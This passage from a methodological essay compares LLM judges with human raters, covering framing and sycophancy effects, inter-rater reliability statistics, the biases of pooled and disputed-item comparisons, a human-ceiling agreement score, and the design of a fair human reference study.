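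Bose compares the results with a human effect of about 50 points, taken from the literature rather than from new participants. That matches the original 1981 experiment, but DeKay found a gap of 24 points among American adults given similarly incomplete descriptions. By either figure, the model was less affected than people when the prompt didn't name the experiment and more affected when it did. The prompt that didn't name it gives the fairer comparison, since psychologists don't usually tell participants which effect they are studying.

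Even the 2-point effect isn't good evidence of steadiness, because the model chose the certain option almost every time under both descriptions. Its preference for that option may have been too strong for the wording to change, as with the decided rater in Huang's formula. A test with a gamble attractive enough for the model to choose about half the time would show whether the wording mattered.

### LLM judges and contradictory answers

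*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* measures how often models contradict themselves on the kind of task that AI developers give to LLM judges, but it has no human comparison. Fourteen models answered pairs of opposite questions. Averaged over four tasks, the share of pairs with contradictory answers ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B. Random answers would contradict each other half the time, so two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, did worse than chance.

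The leading models in the test, from 2024 and 2025, contradicted themselves in 6% to 8% of pairs. Some of these contradictions may be random variation between repeated runs, especially for models whose randomness the team couldn't switch off. A model's rate could also differ between tasks. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items but only 4.3% of the grammar items.

People sometimes contradict themselves in this way too. In Bloem and Rahman's mobile banking survey, favourable answers were 17.7 percentage points more common when the statement was worded "trustworthy" than when it was worded "not trustworthy". The shares agreeing with each statement must therefore add up to about 118%, so if the two groups were alike, at least 17.7% of people would agree with both statements when they saw each one separately. That is more than double the contradiction rate of the best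 LLM judges, but giving an opinion about banking is different from labelling a toxic comment, and the people may have been answering in a hurry.

The type of judgment probably matters as much as the type of rater. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested four smaller models on arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They changed only one speaker's name, replacing it with "Me". When the attacker was "Me" instead of someone else, the models were 12 percentage points less likely to say that the attacker had behaved worst. The difference was 16.5 points when the prompt left out the attack itself. But changing the name had almost no effect on whether the models detected an attack.

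Survey research suggests a similar pattern in people. Kern and colleagues cite evidence that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. A comparison on factual labels could therefore make both people and models look steady while providing little evidence of how either would rate a man's reasoning.

### Where people have been steadier

People are clearly steadier than chatbots from 2023 and 2024 on reversed moral questions, and than two models that simulated respondents on reactions to political news. They may also be steadier in medicine. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that models making clinical recommendations often had larger cognitive biases than practising doctors, though not all of these biases are framing effects. For labelling tweets, whether people are steadier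 depends on the model and the question, and the steadiest models did better than the human groups.

In these studies, people are steadier than models mostly as groups, because individual shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average. Individual people could therefore have shifted by much more than the human gap of 4.6 points. A team with only one or two raters per item doesn't get the steadiness that comes from averaging a large panel.

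None of these comparisons gave people and models the same neutral and flattering questions about the quality of someone's reasoning, so nobody has yet shown that people are steadier on that task. A fair test would ask one person and one model both questions about the same transcripts, leaving the person enough time between answers to forget the first. It would also ask each of them some identical questions twice, because a person's answers to the same question may vary much more than a model's.

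## Comparing a model with human raters who disagree

A fair test of people and models needs human scores steady enough to compare a model with, and panels differ greatly in this respect. The nine raters in Tiwari's benchmark had a panel ICC of 0.996, so differences between the answers explained nearly all the variation in their average scores. An average of nine people is steadier than one person's score, however. A standard formula connects the two:

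panel ICC = k × single-rater ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × single-rater ICC)

Here k is the number of raters. A value of 0.996 for nine raters implies about 0.97 for one, which is still very high. The answers came from a very small model, and some were only three characters long, so raters may have found it easy to tell the good ones from the bad.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement among experts. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities. Over all eight it was 0.269, or 0.525 for the average of the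 three psychiatrists. By the formula above, even the average of nine such psychiatrists would reach only 0.77. They disagreed more about replies to suicidal messages, where a bad reply can do far more harm, than about replies concerning attention disorders.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist barely distinguished between replies on this measure, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360. That psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies (96%) that another psychiatrist rated 4, but also to 89% of the rest, so the 96% doesn't show that the two held opposite views of the same replies.

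Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. But the ICC was slightly positive, so the three raters agreed a little about which replies were better. Alpha also falls when raters use different parts of the scale, and the two psychiatrists' averages were 1.7 points apart.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they gave high grades only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold different values that averaging can't reconcile. That may be true of their views on whether a chatbot should give a disclaimer. But whether a reply contains one is a question of fact, and the psychiatrists would probably have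 agreed on it if the questionnaire had asked about it separately.

Clearer instructions can improve agreement considerably. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students labelled texts from 14 political science studies. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. For one of the studies with low agreement, the students wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. It probably helped that they had written the new rules and had seen the texts before. But most of the newer models, which had neither advantage, also agreed more with the students under the new rules.

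### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Raters who disagree with each other may each be quite consistent. Qiu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other least when judging how similar two responses were in meaning, but they also repeated their own earlier scores most often on that task (19 of 24 cases). Carelessness is a poor explanation for their disagreement, because they gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks that showed them two identical responses.

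The strict psychiatrist would probably do well on a repeat test too, because they gave 92% of the replies the same boundaries score. The lenient one might do equally well, so the test wouldn't show which of them had the better standard.

Judge models sometimes give the same text different scores when they rate it again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines the extent of this inconsistency. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models scored each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

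Tiwari's two model judges gave the same score when rerun far more often, but this didn't make their scores accurate. Scores from LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent judge, correlated with the human average at 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics. Averaging a hundred runs would hardly have helped, because its scores barely varied from run to run.

A judge can also be repeatable because it gives many responses the same score. In the 2025 experiment with ten repeats, Llama 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both responses the same score in more than 42% of pairs.

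### Why a pooled label flatters the model

Researchers often compare how well a model agrees with a panel's pooled label with how well the human raters agree with one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, explain why this comparison is unfair. Pooling removes much of the noise from individual ratings, so the model has a steadier target to match than the raters do.

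Suppose six people rate many texts, and half the variation in each person's scores comes from the quality of the texts and half from noise. The correlation between any two people is then 0.50. Now add a model whose scores are exactly as noisy as a person's. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, the model's scores have a variance of 2 and the average of the six people has a variance of 1 + 1/6. The correlation between them is:

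1 ÷ √(2 × (1 + 1/6)) = 0.65

The model seems to beat people by 0.15, although it is no better than any of them. He and colleagues correct for this by holding out one person at a time and comparing that person with the pooled ratings of the others. In the example, a held-out person's correlation with the average of the other five is 1 ÷ √(2 × (1 + 1/5)), which rounds to 0.65, the same as the model's, so the model no longer seems better.

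He and colleagues applied this to three sets of human ratings from software engineering, which covered code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (the notes programmers write about each change they make). The table gives some results for the model that each original study found best. All the figures are alphas, and the pooled label is the median.

| What people rated | Model and pooled label | People and one another | Held-out person and the rest |
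|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well commit messages explain the reason for a change | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, for 200 disputed messages | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| How well commit messages describe the change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Content of summaries of Java code | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The model appears to beat people on readability and reasons in the usual comparison, but people are slightly ahead in the held-out comparison. Their lead on readability could be due to chance, and their lead on reasons is only 0.03. On the 200 messages where raters differed by at least two points, GPT-4 still leads by 0.06, which could also be due to chance. He and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with each person separately, without pooling, and found that GPT-4 had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 on these messages.

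Newer models didn't consistently agree more closely with the pooled labels than older models did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each did so in at most four of nine comparisons. They answered prompts written for the older models, which may have lowered their agreement. Lower agreement also doesn't prove that they judge code worse than people do, because the labels only record what people thought.

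Models come closer to people when both apply written rules to sort texts into two categories. In the seven political science studies where the doctoral students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61 with each other and 0.47 to 0.64 with each model except the oldest. In the other seven studies, the students' alpha was 0.28 with each other and slightly higher with the same models, at 0.29 to 0.44.

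### Disputed items favour the newcomer

Holding a person out doesn't remove a second bias, which appears when researchers look only at the items that people dispute. Suppose a panel of three equally careful people rates summaries that all deserve a 4, and each is equally likely to give a 3, a 4 or a 5. A researcher keeps only the summaries that received three different scores. On these, two panel members differ by an average of (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3, or 1.33 points, while a fourth, equally careful person differs from a panel member by an average of only 0.89 points. The fourth person looks like a better judge only because the researcher picked the summaries on which the other three happened to disagree.

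He and colleagues found the same pattern in real ratings. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by 0.43 when judging the content of disputed code summaries. To check this, they substituted one person's rating for the model's and used only the other two ratings to decide which summaries were disputed. The substituted rating led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two ratings. A lead on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that a model has better judgment than people.

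With at least six raters, a researcher can use three to identify disputed items and three others for the comparison. He and colleagues tried all 20 possible splits for the commit messages, and GPT-4's average lead on reasons fell to 0.03. But each half of the panel is small, so the pooled labels are noisier.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, human-ceiling agreement (HCA), which doesn't need pooled labels. A model that scores at random gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. For each item, the researcher calculates the average distance between two people's ratings, between the model's rating and a person's, and between a random rating and a person's. The item's weight is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if that is negative. Then:

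HCA = sum of weight × (random distance − model distance) ÷ sum of weight × (random distance − human distance)

He and colleagues give an example with three items, where the random scores are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5.

| Human ratings | Model's rating | Random distance | Human distance | Model distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
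| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | any | 1.73 | 2.67 | any | 0 |

The top of the fraction is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1, or 2.67, and the bottom is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67, or 4.44, so the HCA is 0.60. The third item has no effect because people disagree about it more than they would if they scored at random. On reasons in commit messages, GPT-4 had an HCA of 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.76.

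This weighting suits a researcher who regards disagreement as noise. Half of the commit messages were disputed, but these had only 17% of the weight. Someone who thinks disagreement is information would object that HCA nearly ignores the most interesting cases.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Raters sometimes disagree because the task allows more than one correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks indeterminate and argues that making raters choose a single answer can distort the comparison with a model.

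Suppose ten people must say whether a comment is toxic. Four think it clearly is, two think it clearly isn't, and four think either answer would be reasonable. If those in doubt say no, six of the ten vote no, and the majority label is "not toxic". A model whose judgments split in the same proportions, but which says yes when in doubt, will answer yes about eight times in ten. Each yes disagrees with the label, even though the model differs from the people only in how it handles doubt.

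A second panel might have four people who are sure the comment is toxic and six who are sure it isn't. Their vote would also be four to six, so yes-or-no answers can't distinguish the two panels. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In the first panel, eight people would then include "yes" and six would include "no", compared with four and six in the second. Another solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

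In the simulations, when raters could express doubt, one rating per item was enough to choose a judge model about as well as with three ratings per item without that option. But when a single rating determined whether to allow or block a text, the decision differed from that of the whole population for 30% of items.

Guerdan and colleagues then used existing human ratings to compare five models as filters for toxic comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on the usual measure of agreement, but its decisions matched the raters' 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, the best of the five.

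That result, however, depends on how often raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to guess this rate, because nobody had asked the raters for every reasonable answer and the data combined those two answers. The 34% figure assumes a rate of 30%. If the true rate was 20% or lower, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of the five models. As the assumed rate went from 0 to 40%, Mistral Small's match with the raters rose from 6% to 100%, probably because it called almost every comment toxic. The missing information about raters' doubt can therefore change which model looks best, but the data don't establish that the usual method chose badly.

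Letting raters select several answers helps only when individual raters are in doubt. The strict and lenient psychiatrists both seem to have been sure of their standards, so each might have selected just one answer.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under clear rules. If 20 of 100 comments are ambiguous and people call 30 of the other 80 toxic, the share of toxic comments is between 30% and 50%. The range may be too wide to be useful, and it will be too narrow if researchers overlook some ambiguous comments.

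### Designing a better human reference

None of these methods corrects for framing. Suppose a flattering question raises every person's score by two points but has no effect on a model's scores. A held-out person will still match the rest of the panel, while the model's scores will be two points lower than the pooled label. The model will look like the worse judge because the framing didn't change its scores.

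To avoid this, researchers have to ask the same people both kinds of question, in two sessions at least a week apart. For example, 30 people could each rate 12 transcripts under both questions, and four more under the same neutral question both times. Each person would give 32 ratings, for a total of 960. At three minutes per rating, this is 48 hours of paid work.

If raters' true shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1, the study would measure the average shift to within about 0.6 points. The reliability of each person's measured shift would be 0.93. But if people's shifts differ as little relative to noise as they typically do in studies of the truth effect, the reliability would be only about 0.50. The study could still estimate the average shift well, but it would provide little information about any one person's shift.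 Both calculations assume that flattery has the same effect on every transcript.

Researchers should use at least two versions of each kind of question. If two neutral wordings produce different scores, some of the apparent effect of flattery may come from word choices unrelated to praise. Adding versions leaves fewer ratings for each wording, though, and doesn't show which wording is right.

A quarter of the ratings are spent on repeated transcripts. These provide 120 pairs in which a rater answers the same question twice, enough to estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 13%. The estimate could still be too low if raters remember their first answers.

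Half the raters should get the neutral question first, and the order of the transcripts should vary between raters. Otherwise, if raters became stricter between sessions, the change would look like an effect of the second question. Balancing the order requires little beyond planning, but it can't remove a lasting influence, such as a flattering question that still affects a rater's opinion of a transcript a week later.

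Raters shouldn't know who or what produced the target, since their expectations could affect their scores, and they shouldn't see the model's ratings before finishing their own. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, asked experts to choose the four most important references in a paper. The experts often changed their choices after looking at the models' answers. They may have corrected real oversights, but their revised choices were no longer independent of the models. Hiding this information takes little effort but doesn't always work, because a chatbot's style can reveal the source, and raters may still guess the purpose of a flattering question.

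He and colleagues recommend publishing individual ratings, so that other researchers can leave out some raters or test a different way of pooling. Each rating should carry an anonymous code for the person who gave it. In the code-summary data, three of nine people rated each summary, but the published scores don't identify who gave which, so nobody can use them to work out how lenient any one person was. Researchers should also publish the exact questions, as in the human evaluation statements that Schoch and colleagues proposed. Publication takes some effort to protect raters' privacy, and it can't reveal the effect of wording that wasn't tested in the study.

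The final step is to report people's shifts and the model's in the same units, each with its uncertainty. For people, the uncertainty should account for the choice of both raters and transcripts, and for the model, it should include variation between repeated runs. The confidence intervals in He et al. omit variation between runs, and in the code-summary task each model scored each summary only once. Repeated runs cost far less than hiring more people, but they are informative only about that model.

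Researchers should also compare the model with individual people, because the panel's average can be misleading. Suppose people's true shifts average zero but have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A model whose scores shift by half a point would look less steady than the panel's average but would be steadier than about 74% of the people on the panel.
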